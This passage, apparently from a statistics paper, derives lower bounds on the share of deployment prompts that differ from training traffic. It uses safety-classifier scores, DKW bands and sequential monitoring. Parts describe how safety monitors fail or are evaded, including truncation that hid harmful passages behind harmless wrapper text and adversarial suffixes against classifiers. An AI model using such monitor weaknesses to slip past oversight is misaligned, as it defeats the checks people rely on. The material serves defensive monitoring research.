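### Prompts that are not independent draws

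A lower bound on ε comes from a drop between F and G. Anything that pushes F_n and G_m apart by more than the radii allow will make the bound too large, and the inequality offers no guarantee against this if the data violate its assumptions.

Independence probably fails most often because many prompts come from the same person. In an extreme case, 2,000 deployment prompts come from 100 users who send 20 each, and each user's prompts all fall on the same side of t. Half of all users are on the low side, so G(t) = 0.5. The sample then contains only 100 independent observations, and G_m(t) differs from G(t) by more than 0.033, the radius for 2,000 independent observations, about 48% of the time instead of at most 2.5%. The correct radius for 100 observations is 0.148.

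Resampling a small pool has the same problem. In one experiment, Leong ran 22 adversarial prompts through a monitor 40 times with different random seeds and window sizes, and he warns that the 14 resulting detections are not independent.

One way to get independent samples is to draw one prompt per user, but this changes Q because a heavy user then counts as much as an occasional one. The alternative is to draw prompts at random, with replacement, from the complete log. These draws are independent even if one user wrote a tenth of the log, because Q is then the log's own distribution. The resulting bound applies only to last month's actual traffic, not to what the same users might have sent or will send next month. Taking 2,000 consecutive prompts gives neither kind of guarantee.

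Some theory covers dependent data with enough structure. *A data-dependent DKW inequality for regenerative Markov chains* (2026) treats sequences that restart from scratch at random times, so that the stretches between restarts are independent. The proof applies the ordinary inequality separately to each position within a stretch and combines the results. Chat sessions might fit if they do not influence one another.

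### A score chosen after looking at the data

A developer may use the samples to choose the threshold but not the score. Trying dozens of scores and reporting the one with the largest gap favors scores whose gaps chance has inflated.

The damage is greatest when a classifier is trained to separate the two samples and then scores those same samples. In a no-shift control, Leong randomly split unshifted prompts into groups of 300 and 200, represented each prompt by 768 numbers from a safety classifier, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the groups apart. The regression was right on 94% of the prompts it had trained on but did no better than chance on held-out prompts. With groups of these sizes, 94% accuracy means that the two empirical distribution functions of the regression's scores differ by at least 0.85 at the decision threshold, even though the true distance is zero.

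If the candidates are known in advance, the developer can divide δ among them. In the harm-classifier example, checking all thirteen categories of OpenAI's moderation model instead of one raises the radii from 0.015 to 0.019 and from 0.033 to 0.042. If the score is learned, the developer can fit it on one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

### Training prompts that the scorer has seen

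F describes the scores of new draws from P. If the scorer, or the model whose outputs it rates, has trained on the prompts in the training sample, those prompts may have different scores from new prompts from the same source.

Suppose a harm classifier has learned its training prompts so well that 99% of them score at or below t, when only 95% of new prompts from P would. If the deployment traffic comes entirely from P, 95% of it will score at or below t. The drop from 99% to 95% implies a contamination fraction of 1 − 0.95/0.99, or about 4%, though the true fraction is zero. With small samples the radii may be wide enough to cover the false drop, but with large ones the method will report it almost every time.

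Anomaly scores that compare a prompt with a reference set are even more vulnerable to this problem, because a prompt in the set has itself as a neighbor at distance zero and so looks more typical than any new prompt could.

The remedy is to set prompts aside at random before any training begins, and also to keep them out of the scorer's training data and reference set. If an outside scorer's training data are secret, we cannot be sure that they exclude prompts that have been public for years.

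### A scorer that changes between the samples

Upgrading the classifier between the two scoring runs is an obvious danger, but smaller changes to the pipeline can do as much harm. Leong found an example in reasoning models used as safety monitors. These models use part of their output token limit for hidden reasoning. If the limit is too low, they return nothing and the software records a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave no valid score on any of 100 prompts. For half of its scores to be valid, o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and about 117 on harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix.

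If a tighter cap in deployment turns 20% of the scores into a default value, the deployment scores follow a mixture of 80% genuine scores and 20% defaults. This is the contamination model with ε = 0.20, except that the contamination comes from the scorer. A default below t cuts the share of high scores from 5% to 4%, and a default above t cuts the share of low scores from 95% to 76%. Either way the share falls by a fifth, so large samples would put the bound close to 0.20 even if the traffic had not changed.

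Truncation can have a similar effect. Leong's software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, so the classifiers received only harmless wrapper text for 200 of the 300 long prompts he built to hide harmful passages.

A developer can avoid most of this by scoring both samples in one run, in random order, with the same model version, instructions, length limits and rules for reading the output. The run should record a failed response as missing instead of giving it a number. A difference between the samples in the share of missing scores is worth investigating before computing anything else. If a single run isn't possible, rescoring some of the old prompts will show whether the scorer has changed.

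### Recomputing the bound every week

The guarantee covers one computation on samples whose size does not depend on the results, so it does not extend to repeated monitoring. If a developer computes a new bound each week with δ = 0.05, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too large. If the weeks were independent and each bound had the full 5% chance, the probability of at least one bound being too large over 52 weeks would be 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

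Adding each week's prompts to one growing sample doesn't solve the problem. Budde and colleagues point out that errors still accumulate over repeated looks, and that even the final result loses its guarantee if the decision to stop depended on the data. Someone who stops at the first alarming number will tend to stop when the sample is extreme by chance.

They fix this by splitting the error probability δ across the computations. The i-th computation, counting from i = 1, gets δ/2^i, so the total never exceeds δ however long the monitoring lasts. They also let the sample grow with the square of i, which more than offsets the shrinking shares. A team that scores the same number of prompts every week doesn't have this growing sample and should spread δ more evenly. The next table gives the radius for 2,000 deployment prompts a week when the deployment bands have a total error probability of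 0.05.

| Error probability in week i | Week 1 | Week 12 | Week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ every week (no overall guarantee) | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| δ/52, for one year only | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| δ/2^i | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| 6δ/(π²i²) | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.055 |

The equal split is the simplest choice for a monitor with a fixed end date, and the last row is a sensible default for a monitor without one. Only the error probability for the deployment bands needs to be split across weeks. If the same scored training sample is used all year, its band contains F either every week or never, so one share of the error probability covers the whole year.

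For a single growing sample there is a neater solution. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, prove a version of the DKW inequality that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. With probability at least about 0.95, the error never exceeds

0.85 sqrt( (log log(en) + 8.3) / n )

at any n from 1 onward, where e ≈ 2.718. This gives 0.087 for 1,000 scores, 0.028 for 10,000 and 0.0088 for 100,000, roughly twice the fixed-sample radius. In return, the developer can look after every prompt, stop for any reason, and even go back and use the band from an earlier date.

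Howard and Ramdas require every observation to come from the same distribution. In a deployment stream, Q must therefore stay constant, which someone monitoring for change cannot assume. Their band works well for slowly accumulating evidence about stable traffic. When the traffic may change from week to week, it is safer to take a separate sample each week and split the error probability across the weeks, because each week can then have its own Q.

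### Traffic that changes within a sample

Even a single week mixes weekdays with weekends. If the draws are independent but come from different distributions, G_m estimates the average of their distribution functions. *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026) shows that the one-sided bound survives with an extra factor of e:

Pr( sup [G_m(t) − Ḡ(t)] > λ ) ≤ e · exp(−2mλ²),

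where Ḡ is the average. The proof uses Reeve's result; with Massart's alone, the factor would be 2e. Reversing the sign of the scores gives the same bound in the other direction. For 2,000 prompts and an error probability of 0.05, the one-sided radius rises from 0.027 to 0.032.

The contamination model carries over to the average. If the i-th prompt comes from (1 − ε_i)P + ε_i R_i, then averaging over the m prompts gives

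Ḡ = (1 − ε̄)F + ε̄H̄,

where ε̄ is the average of the ε_i, and H̄ averages the score distributions of the R_i with weights proportional to ε_i. A valid lower bound is then a bound on the average contamination over the week. It could reflect a steady 3% or a single bad day at 21%.

Estimation is harder when later prompts depend on earlier ones, as when an attacker adapts to refusals. Mineiro and Howard (2023), in *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity*, handle this case with almost no assumptions. They again estimate an average, this time of each observation's distribution given everything before it. They bound this average at a grid of thresholds, refine the grid step by step, and fill the gaps using the fact that a cumulative distribution function never decreases. The resulting bands are valid at all times but may never become narrow. This is unavoidable, because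 earlier work proved that under arbitrary dependence the empirical distribution function need not approach its target. The bands do narrow if the scores don't concentrate in ever smaller intervals.

### A monitor for safety classifiers

Leong's study shows what a developer gives up by settling for detection. Its KS monitor detected 86.8% of the changes in a benchmark of 800 runs, one for each combination of four safety classifiers, five kinds of shift, twenty random seeds and two window sizes. The shifts include paraphrased harmful prompts, public jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes. Each run uses a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor compares the first 100 or 200 scores in the stream with an equally long window of recent scores. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams without shift.

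With windows of 100, the alarm came on average 39.7 prompts after the shift began. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm. The runs not counted as detections had an alarm either before the shift began or on the matching unshifted stream. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the classifiers, but the streams used to set the threshold overlapped with those used to test it, so the true rates may be higher.

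The abrupt switch to shifted prompts also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. In a simulation with a constant trickle of shifted prompts, the monitor with windows of 100 reached 80% detection only when shifted prompts made up 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same rate at 4% but took about 930 prompts. When Leong replaced the harmless prompts with a broader harmless mix from five sources, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. These alarms counted as false because the new prompts were harmless, but the distribution had changed.

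The sliding-window monitor has no guarantee that holds over an unlimited period, as Leong acknowledges, and it doesn't bound ε. With 100 scores in the reference and 100 in the window, each DKW radius is 0.148, so the observed gap must exceed 0.296 before the developer can claim that any traffic came from outside P.

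## Deriving the lower bound on the contamination fraction

If 3% of the deployment traffic comes from outside P, the share of scores at or below any threshold can't differ from the training share by more than 3 percentage points. A true gap of 10 points therefore rules out a contamination fraction of 3%. A developer observes the gap only in samples, where chance may have widened it, but the DKW bands limit how much of the gap could be due to chance.

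### From the mixture to the largest gap

Start with the mixture equation for the scores, G(t) = (1 − ε)F(t) + εH(t), and subtract F(t) from both sides:

G(t) − F(t) = ε[H(t) − F(t)].

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the left side is at most ε in size at every threshold, including the one where the gap is largest:

ε ≥ sup |F(t) − G(t)|.

The right side is the KS distance between F and G. It equals ε only if some threshold separates the two sources perfectly, for example if every prompt from P scores at or below 0.4 and every prompt from R scores above 0.4.

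To replace F and G by the staircases F_n and G_m, use the two DKW bands that share δ equally. With probability at least 1 − δ, both hold:

|F_n(t) − F(t)| ≤ r_n for all t,

|G_m(t) − G(t)| ≤ r_m for all t.

Going from F_n to G_m by way of F and G then gives

|F_n(t) − G_m(t)| ≤ r_n + |F(t) − G(t)| + r_m ≤ r_n + ε + r_m.

Solving for ε, and using zero whenever the result is negative, gives the KS version of the lower bound:

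L_KS = max(0, sup |F_n(t) − G_m(t)| − r_n − r_m).

L_KS can exceed ε only if one of the bands misses its target, so Pr(L_KS > ε) ≤ δ.

In the harm-classifier example, the radii at δ = 0.05 are 0.0148 for the 10,000 training prompts and 0.0331 for the 2,000 deployment prompts. If the gap of 0.10 at t is the largest, the bound is L_KS = 0.10 − 0.0148 − 0.0331 = 0.052. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that at least 5.2% of the traffic came from outside P. The two samples of five scores had a much larger gap of 0.6, but each of their radii is 0.66, so their bound is zero.

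### The same number bounds total variation

L_KS is also a lower bound on the total variation distance between P and Q, even without the mixture assumption. The bands imply that the KS distance is at least L_KS, and total variation is never smaller than the KS distance.

Inouzhe uses the more general fact that the averages of any function of the inputs with values between 0 and 1 differ under P and Q by at most the total variation distance. Thresholding a score at t is the special case in which the function equals 1 when the score is at or below t and 0 otherwise.

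If the two score densities cross only once, the event whose probability differs most between P and Q is the set of all scores on one side of the crossing, so it is enough to consider thresholds. For such densities, and under a condition on their ratio, Inouzhe notes that a one-sided KS bound is below the total variation distance by an amount that shrinks like one over the square root of the smaller sample size, up to logarithmic factors.

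Assuming the mixture equation hardly limits when the bound on ε applies, because every pair P and Q satisfies the equation with some weight. Only the assumptions about sampling and scoring can fail.

### Dividing instead of subtracting

The KS version discards information by bounding |H(t) − F(t)| by 1. Suppose low scores have become rarer, so G(t) is below F(t). Since H(t) cannot be negative, H(t) − F(t) is at least −F(t), and the drop from F(t) to G(t) is at most εF(t) instead of ε. If a fifth of the training prompts score at or below t, a contamination fraction of 10% can lower that share by at most 2 percentage points.

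Using H(t) ≥ 0 in the mixture equation gives

G(t) ≥ (1 − ε)F(t), so ε ≥ 1 − G(t)/F(t) if F(t) > 0.

Using H(t) ≤ 1 gives

1 − G(t) ≥ (1 − ε)[1 − F(t)], so ε ≥ 1 − [1 − G(t)]/[1 − F(t)] if F(t) < 1.

We get these inequalities by applying the formula for ε_min to the events "the score is at most t" and "the score is above t". The first event gives a useful bound when low scores have become rarer, and the second when high scores have.

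We now replace each unknown probability by the least favorable value in its band:

L_low(t) = 1 − [G_m(t) + r_m] / [F_n(t) − r_n],

L_high(t) = 1 − [1 − G_m(t) + r_m] / [1 − F_n(t) − r_n].

These formulas need a guard against small denominators. Suppose that 1% of the scores in each sample are at or below t. With the radii above, the denominator of L_low(t) is 0.01 − 0.0148 = −0.0048, the ratio is about −9, and L_low(t) is about 10, which would be a contamination fraction of 1,000%. The band allows F(t) to be zero at this threshold, so the threshold gives no information about ε and the developer should skip it. The bound in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* needs a similar guard, because its numerator and denominator can both be negative, which makes their ratio positive but meaningless.

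Denominators slightly above zero are harmless, as one can see by rewriting the formula:

L_low(t) = [F_n(t) − G_m(t) − r_n − r_m] / [F_n(t) − r_n].

The numerator equals the KS version's value at t when low scores have become rarer. It can be positive only if F_n(t) exceeds r_n + r_m, which is 0.048 in the example, so a range of low scores that holds less than 4.8% of the training sample never contributes a positive value. The denominator is less than 1, so dividing by it increases any positive value. The same holds for L_high(t) when high scores have become rarer.

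It follows that the ratio version is never below the KS version. It is also positive in exactly the same cases, as Blanchard and colleagues observe for a more general bound. Dividing therefore detects no additional shifts, but it certifies a larger fraction for those that subtraction detects.

The KS version is still the one to use for total variation, because the ratio version can exceed the total variation distance. In the example of code and recipes, a score that separates the two topics would bring the ratio version close to 0.12 in large samples, but the total variation distance is 0.06.

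### Two numerical cases

For the harm classifier, the bands give F(t) of at least 0.935 and G(t) of at most 0.883. The ratio version gives 1 − 0.883/0.935 = 0.056, slightly more than the 0.052 from subtraction. L_high(t) is negative because high scores became more common.

If the observed shares were exact and every foreign prompt scored above t, the true fraction would be 0.105, and the bound is a little over half of that. If some foreign prompts score at or below t, the true fraction is higher.

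Dividing gains so little here because F(t) is close to 1. Suppose instead that the range of scores at or below some much lower threshold holds 20% of the training prompts and 10% of the deployment prompts, with the same sample sizes. The gap is again 10 percentage points, so the KS version is again 0.052. The ratio version is

1 − (0.10 + 0.0331)/(0.20 − 0.0148) = 0.28.

A mixture that was 95% P would contain at least 19% low-scoring prompts, but the sample contains only 10%. Even with a generous allowance for sampling error in both samples, P can make up at most 72% of the traffic.

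The next table varies the size of the range while keeping the 10-point drop. The last column treats the observed shares as exact.

| Training share F_n(t) | Deployment share G_m(t) | KS version | Ratio version | 1 − G_m(t)/F_n(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.105 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.052 | 0.107 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.281 | 0.500 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.052 | 0.495 | 0.833 |

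The most informative threshold can be far from the one at which the developer blocks prompts. Someone who watches only high harm scores may miss that a common kind of harmless prompt has become half as frequent.

### Why the developer may pick the best threshold afterwards

Each DKW band covers all thresholds at once, so if both bands hold, L_low(t) and L_high(t) are at most ε at every t where the guard allows them. The largest of these values is therefore also at most ε.

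Ordinary confidence intervals cover a single threshold chosen in advance, so it would be a mistake to use them and report the largest value. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found this mistake in many audits of differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one person's record can change the output of training. In a typical audit, the auditor trains many models with a certain record and many without it, then scores each model on how strongly it seems to have learned the record. The auditor derives a lower bound on the privacy loss from the two lists of scores.

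The arithmetic is nearly the same as above. Let F be the distribution of scores without the record and G the distribution with it, and let r be a lower limit on F(t) divided by an upper limit on G(t). In the simplest form of differential privacy, the bound at threshold t is log r, and L_low(t) is 1 − 1/r.

Many auditors computed an exact binomial interval at each threshold and reported the largest bound. When Dorseuil and colleagues reanalyzed published audits, these uncorrected bounds exceeded the theoretical maximum up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allows. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller. The error had gone unnoticed because most audits produce bounds so far below the theoretical maximum that even an inflated one looks plausible.

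Dorseuil and colleagues list several remedies. The auditor can fix the threshold in advance, choose it on separate data, divide the error probability among a fixed grid of thresholds, or use a DKW band. In *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) choose a grid on separate training runs and divide the error probability among its points. They also give DKW as an alternative that needs no separate runs.

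A developer who measures shift has the same options. In the harm-classifier example, exact binomial limits at a threshold fixed before anyone saw the scores would give a lower bound of about 0.085 instead of 0.056. If the developer isn't sure where the difference will show up, being able to search across thresholds is probably more useful than a narrower interval.

### The procedure

1. Fix the score s, the error probability δ and the sample sizes n and m before looking at any scores.
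2. Draw n prompts at random from held-out training data and m at random from deployment traffic, and score all of them in one run.
3. Compute r_n = sqrt(log(4/δ)/(2n)) and r_m = sqrt(log(4/δ)/(2m)).
4. List every distinct score that occurs in either sample. At each value t on the list, compute F_n(t) and G_m(t).
5. Compute L_low(t) wherever F_n(t) > r_n, and L_high(t) wherever 1 − F_n(t) > r_n. Skip all other cases.
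6. Report the largest value from step 5, or zero if none is positive, together with δ, n, m and the threshold that produced it.

The list in step 4 has at most n + m entries. It covers every possible threshold, because neither staircase changes between neighboring scores. A colleague can use the threshold in step 6 to see which scores have become rarer, and can quickly find out what the deployment traffic lacks by reading some of the training prompts in that range.

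With probability at least 1 − δ, the reported number is at most ε_min for the scores, and therefore at most ε_min for the inputs and at most the true weight ε. If the developer also reports L_KS as a bound on total variation, both claims hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, since they follow from the same two bands.

A developer who commits in advance to looking only for a drop in the share of low scores can get a slightly larger lower bound. The bound can then fail only if F_n is too high or G_m is too low, so the one-sided DKW inequality suffices, and log(2/δ) replaces log(4/δ) in both radii. For the harm classifier, the ratio version of the bound rises from 0.056 to 0.060.

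### Ancestors in multiple testing

Statisticians first derived bounds of this kind for large sets of hypothesis tests. A biologist who compares 5,000 genes between two groups of patients gets 5,000 p-values. For a gene with no real difference, the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Genes with a real difference tend to have small p-values. The p-values therefore follow a mixture in which P is the uniform distribution, R is unknown and ε is the share of false null hypotheses.

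Genovese and Wasserman (2004), in *A Stochastic Process Approach to False Discovery Control*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ this share is at least

max over t of [G_m(t) − t − r] / (1 − t), where r = sqrt(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

This is L_high(t) with F_n(t) = t and r_n = 0. The uniform distribution is known exactly, so we need only one band, and it gets the whole error probability. If 60% of the 5,000 p-values are at most 0.5, then r = 0.019 at δ = 0.05, and the bound at t = 0.5 is (0.60 − 0.50 − 0.019)/0.5 = 0.16. At least 16% of the genes differ between the groups, though we can't tell which ones from the bound.

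Meinshausen and Rice (2006), in *Estimating the Proportion of False Null Hypotheses*, extended this bound for an astronomical survey that looks for small objects beyond Neptune. Such an object briefly dims a star by passing in front of it. The survey tests thousands of stars for dimming several times a second, or about 10¹¹ tests a year, and its planners expected between tens and a few thousand real events.

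For 10¹¹ tests and δ = 0.05, a band of constant width has r of about 0.0000043, which corresponds to 430,000 tests. Fewer real events than that could not make the bound positive, however clear each one was. Meinshausen and Rice use a band proportional to sqrt(t(1 − t)), the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability t. This band narrows toward t = 0, where the p-values of real events concentrate.

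They also bound a slightly different quantity, the share of false nulls among the tests actually performed, whereas ε is the probability that a new draw comes from R. In a sample of 2,000 prompts with ε = 0.10, the number of foreign prompts will usually be close to 200 but rarely exactly 200.

Patra and Sen use an average squared gap instead of the largest gap. For each candidate weight, they solve the mixture equation for the unknown distribution function, using the empirical distribution function of the data. If the candidate is too small, the solution isn't a proper distribution function, because it decreases somewhere or leaves the range from 0 to 1. They measure the distance from the solution to the closest proper distribution function. The lower bound is the smallest candidate for which chance could explain this distance.

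They also compared the three bounds in 5,000 simulated datasets per setting, with a nominal error probability of 5%. When the true share was zero, their own bound was wrongly positive in 5% of cases, the Genovese-Wasserman bound in 2% to 3%, and the Meinshausen-Rice bound in 7%. The constant band's error rate is below 5% because r allows for errors in both directions, but only errors in one direction can make the bound too large. Meinshausen and Rice's band relies on a large-sample approximation that converges slowly, which probably explains why its error rate is above 5%. For true shares between 1% and 10%, all three bounds were correct in at least 97% of the datasets.

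### Two unknown distributions

In multiple testing, theory gives the distribution of p-values under the null hypothesis, but no known theory gives the distribution of harm scores for ordinary prompts, so a developer must estimate F as well as G. Blanchard and colleagues solved the problem of estimating from two samples, one clean and one that may be contaminated, in their 2010 paper on novelty detection.

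Their bound uses a set of classifiers that label inputs as ordinary or novel. It requires an error allowance for each sample that holds for every classifier in the set simultaneously. For each classifier, they take the share of the contaminated sample that it labels ordinary and add that sample's allowance. They then take the share of the clean sample that it labels ordinary, subtract that sample's allowance, and divide the first result by the second. One minus the smallest such ratio is a lower bound on the contamination fraction. If the denominator isn't positive, they set the ratio to 1, or to infinity in a later paper. Both choices have the effect of ignoring that classifier.

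The ratio version is the special case in which the classifiers are thresholds, in both directions, on one fixed score, and the allowances are the DKW radii. Using only one score makes the allowances much smaller. Blanchard and colleagues give a general-purpose allowance that depends on the complexity of the classifier set. For thresholds and the sample sizes in the harm-classifier example, it is about 0.11 and 0.23, compared with 0.015 and 0.033 for DKW. With the larger allowances, the bound would be zero.

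Their theorem also justifies looking at ranges in the middle of the scale. The share of scores between two thresholds a and b is a difference of two values of the distribution function, so the same bands cover it with an allowance of twice the radius. Suppose new users send more prompts at both extremes, and the middle range falls from 60% of the training scores to 40% of the deployment scores, with each tail growing from 20% to 30%. The best single threshold among a and b gives 0.066. The range gives

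1 − (0.40 + 0.066)/(0.60 − 0.030) = 0.18.

A developer can add such ranges to step 5 of the procedure without changing δ.

### Bounds that use knowledge of the other source

So far R has been unknown. With a sample from R, the developer could solve the mixture equation for ε. Suppose known jailbreaks score above the harm classifier's threshold 60% of the time, compared with 5% of the training prompts and 15% of the deployment prompts. If all foreign prompts are jailbreaks of this kind, then ε = (0.15 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 0.18, ignoring sampling error. If R were unknown, the 5% and 15% shares would imply only that ε is at least 0.105.

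*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* applies this approach to benchmark questions that have leaked into training data. It compares average scores in three samples: the questions under audit, questions the model has certainly not seen, and questions it certainly has. Each average has a sampling-error allowance of sqrt(log(6/δ)/(2n)), where n is its sample size. If the score is reversed, with seen questions scoring lower than unseen ones, the bound falls to zero but remains valid.

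An auditor can collect questions that a model has certainly seen, but a developer rarely has a representative sample of the new traffic. Using a sample of last year's jailbreaks instead could make the bound invalid. If last year's jailbreaks score above the threshold 60% of the time and this year's do so 90% of the time, the true fraction is 0.10/0.85 ≈ 0.12, but the calculation with last year's sample gives 0.18.

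Other methods assume something about ε instead of R. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) also starts from a clean sample and a contaminated one, but it aims to flag the individual inputs that belong to new categories. Its guarantee on the share of these inputs detected requires a known upper bound on ε. For cases without a known bound, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues tried nine estimators of ε instead. The lower bound derived here can't replace the upper bound because it doesn't limit how large ε can be.

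## Why the bound falls below the true fraction, and by how much

In the harm-classifier example, the ratio version of the bound is 0.056, but the true fraction could easily be three times as large. It is about 0.18 if all the foreign prompts are jailbreaks and 60% of them score above the threshold. The table breaks down the difference between the bound and the true fraction in that case.

| Quantity | Value | Reason for the drop |
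|---|---|---|
| True fraction | 0.182 | |
| Bound from exact shares at t | 0.105 | 40% of jailbreaks score at or below t, as most training prompts do |
| Exact binomial limits, with t fixed in advance | 0.085 | Sampling error |
| Ratio version with DKW bands | 0.056 | Coverage of all thresholds, with one width for all of them |
| KS version | 0.052 | Subtracting instead of dividing |

Overlap between the two sources accounts for about three fifths of the shortfall, and more data would not reduce that part at this threshold. The sampling allowance matters far more when the foreign fraction is small. If only 1% of the traffic were foreign, the allowance would exceed the gap and the bound would be zero.

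### How many prompts a positive bound takes

Take the most favorable score, one that separates P and R perfectly, so that the largest gap between F and G equals ε. With n prompts in each sample, the KS version subtracts 2r_n = sqrt(2 log(4/δ)/n). The expected gap exceeds this allowance when

n > 2 log(4/δ)/ε².

At δ = 0.05 the numerator is 8.76. The ratio version is positive in the same cases, so it needs the same number of prompts. A developer who commits to one direction in advance can replace log(4/δ) by log(2/δ). If the developer also knows F exactly, one band disappears and the condition becomes m > log(1/δ)/(2ε²).

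| ε | Two bands, n per sample | Two bands, direction fixed | F known, direction fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 880 | 740 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 88,000 | 74,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.001 | 8.8 million | 7.4 million | 1.5 million |

At these sizes the expected gap only just matches the allowance, so the certified fraction is close to zero. A KS bound of ε/2 requires four times as many prompts, about 350,000 per sample at ε = 0.01.

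Most of the reduction in the last column comes from dropping the training band, which halves the allowance and by itself cuts the required sample by a factor of four. Developers rarely know F exactly, but they can estimate it closely because held-out training prompts are usually easy to score. With an unlimited supply of them, the two-band method needs about 22,000 deployment prompts at ε = 0.01. A small training sample limits how small a fraction the method can detect. In the harm-classifier example, the band for the 10,000 training prompts has a radius of 0.0148, so no amount of deployment traffic could give a positive bound for a fraction below about 1.5%.

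### Scores that overlap

Real scores don't separate the sources perfectly. Since G(t) − F(t) = ε[H(t) − F(t)], the largest gap between G and F equals ε times the KS distance between H and F. If that distance is 0.5, 10% contamination produces a gap of 5 percentage points, and the required sample is four times as large as it would be with perfect separation.

Normal distributions give a sense of the scale. If training scores follow N(0,1) and foreign scores follow N(μ,1), the KS distance between them is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. AUC is the probability that a random foreign prompt scores higher than a random training prompt.

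| μ | AUC | KS distance between H and F | n per sample at ε = 0.05 | n per sample at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 24,000 | 600,000 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 7,500 | 190,000 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 4,700 | 117,000 |
| Perfect separation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3,500 | 88,000 |

An AUC of 0.92 would count as good for many classifiers, yet it doubles the requirement.

Thresholds are also a narrow class of events. Inouzhe gives an exact formula for the loss when the target is total variation. For any event A,

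P(A) − Q(A) = TV(P, Q) − (the part of |P − Q| that A puts on the wrong side),

where the right side for an input is the side of the distribution, P or Q, that makes it more likely. In the earlier example of new users who send more prompts at both extremes, the middle range of scores loses 20 points and each tail gains 10. The total variation distance between the score distributions is 0.20. The event "above the lower tail" also includes the upper tail, where deployment has 10 points more than training, so a single threshold shows a difference of only 0.10.

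Ranges don't always help with detection, however. If every foreign prompt scores exactly at the training median, any threshold shows at most half of ε, while a narrow range around the median shows nearly all of it. But the range's allowance is twice as large because it has two ends. Both bounds therefore become positive at the same sample size, and past that point the range's bound is about twice as large.

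### The cost of two separate bands

Adding r_n and r_m allows for the possibility that both samples err as far as their bands permit, at the same threshold and in opposite directions. Independent errors seldom combine this badly. Michel and Näf show what a single threshold t, fixed in advance, would allow. They use the standard deviation of the observed gap,

σ(t) = sqrt( F(t)[1 − F(t)]/n + G(t)[1 − G(t)]/m ),

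and subtract 1.645 σ(t) at δ = 0.05. With the observed shares in place of F and G, the harm classifier's σ(t) is 0.0083 and the bound on total variation is 0.086, compared with 0.052 for the KS version. The guarantee is only approximate, because it treats the error as normal.

Separate bands remain common because they are simple and work for any pair of distributions. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) gives each arm of a software comparison a band with half the error probability and then derives limits on the difference.

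The classical two-sample KS test treats both errors together. If F = G, then in large samples

Pr( sup |F_n(t) − G_m(t)| > M sqrt((n + m)/(nm)) ) ≤ 2 exp(−2M²).

At the 5% level, M is 1.36, the critical value in *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024). With this value, the harm classifier's allowance would be 0.033 instead of 0.048, and the number of prompts required per sample at ε = 0.01 would fall from 88,000 to 37,000.

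The constant 2 does not hold at every sample size. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, proved that for two samples of equal size, the constant 2 holds if and only if each sample has at least 458 observations, while the constant e ≈ 2.718 always holds. For the two samples of five scores in the first section, the formula with the constant 2 gives a 33% probability of a gap of at least 0.6, which is below the true 36%. For unequal sizes, Wei and Dudley have only computer checks, mostly up to 200 observations, and a conjecture that the constant 2 holds in all but three cases with very small samples. The conjecture would cover 10,000 training and 2,000 deployment prompts.

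All these results assume F = G, but a lower bound has to hold when F and G differ.

In large samples, the KS allowance is safe there too, provided the samples are independent of each other. The scaled errors F_n − F and G_m − G then behave like Gaussian curves. Comparing covariances shows that the combined error of two samples from one common distribution, a weighted average of F and G, has the same distribution as the combined error of the actual samples plus an independent random multiple of F − G. By Anderson's inequality, adding independent noise to a centered Gaussian curve never makes it more likely to stay inside a symmetric band, so F = G is the worst case. Ties between scores only make the allowance more conservative.

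This argument covers the KS version but not the ratio version, and it is a large-sample approximation. Underwood and Paillusson's inequality holds at every sample size but requires a slightly larger allowance. For two samples of 10,000, the total allowance is about 0.023, compared with 0.019 for the KS constant.

### One threshold fixed in advance

At small ε, the largest loss comes from the DKW band having the same width at every threshold. When a share p of the scores lies above a threshold, the observed share has standard deviation sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). The two-sample radius r_n is about 3 standard deviations at p = 0.5, 7 at p = 0.05 and 47 at p = 0.001. In the perfect-score example with ε = 0.01 and 88,000 prompts per sample, no training prompt scores above the separating threshold, so the observed share above it varies only with the number of foreign prompts. The allowance of 0.01 is about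 30 times the standard deviation of that share.

An exact binomial calculation uses the actual variability of the number of high scores. Suppose the developer knows that 0.1% of training prompts score above a threshold, fixes this threshold in advance and draws 355 deployment prompts. If all of them came from P, the probability that two or more would score above the threshold is just under 5%. Two high scores are therefore enough for a positive bound. If 1% of the traffic is foreign and always scores above the threshold, the developer has about a 90% chance of seeing at least two high scores.

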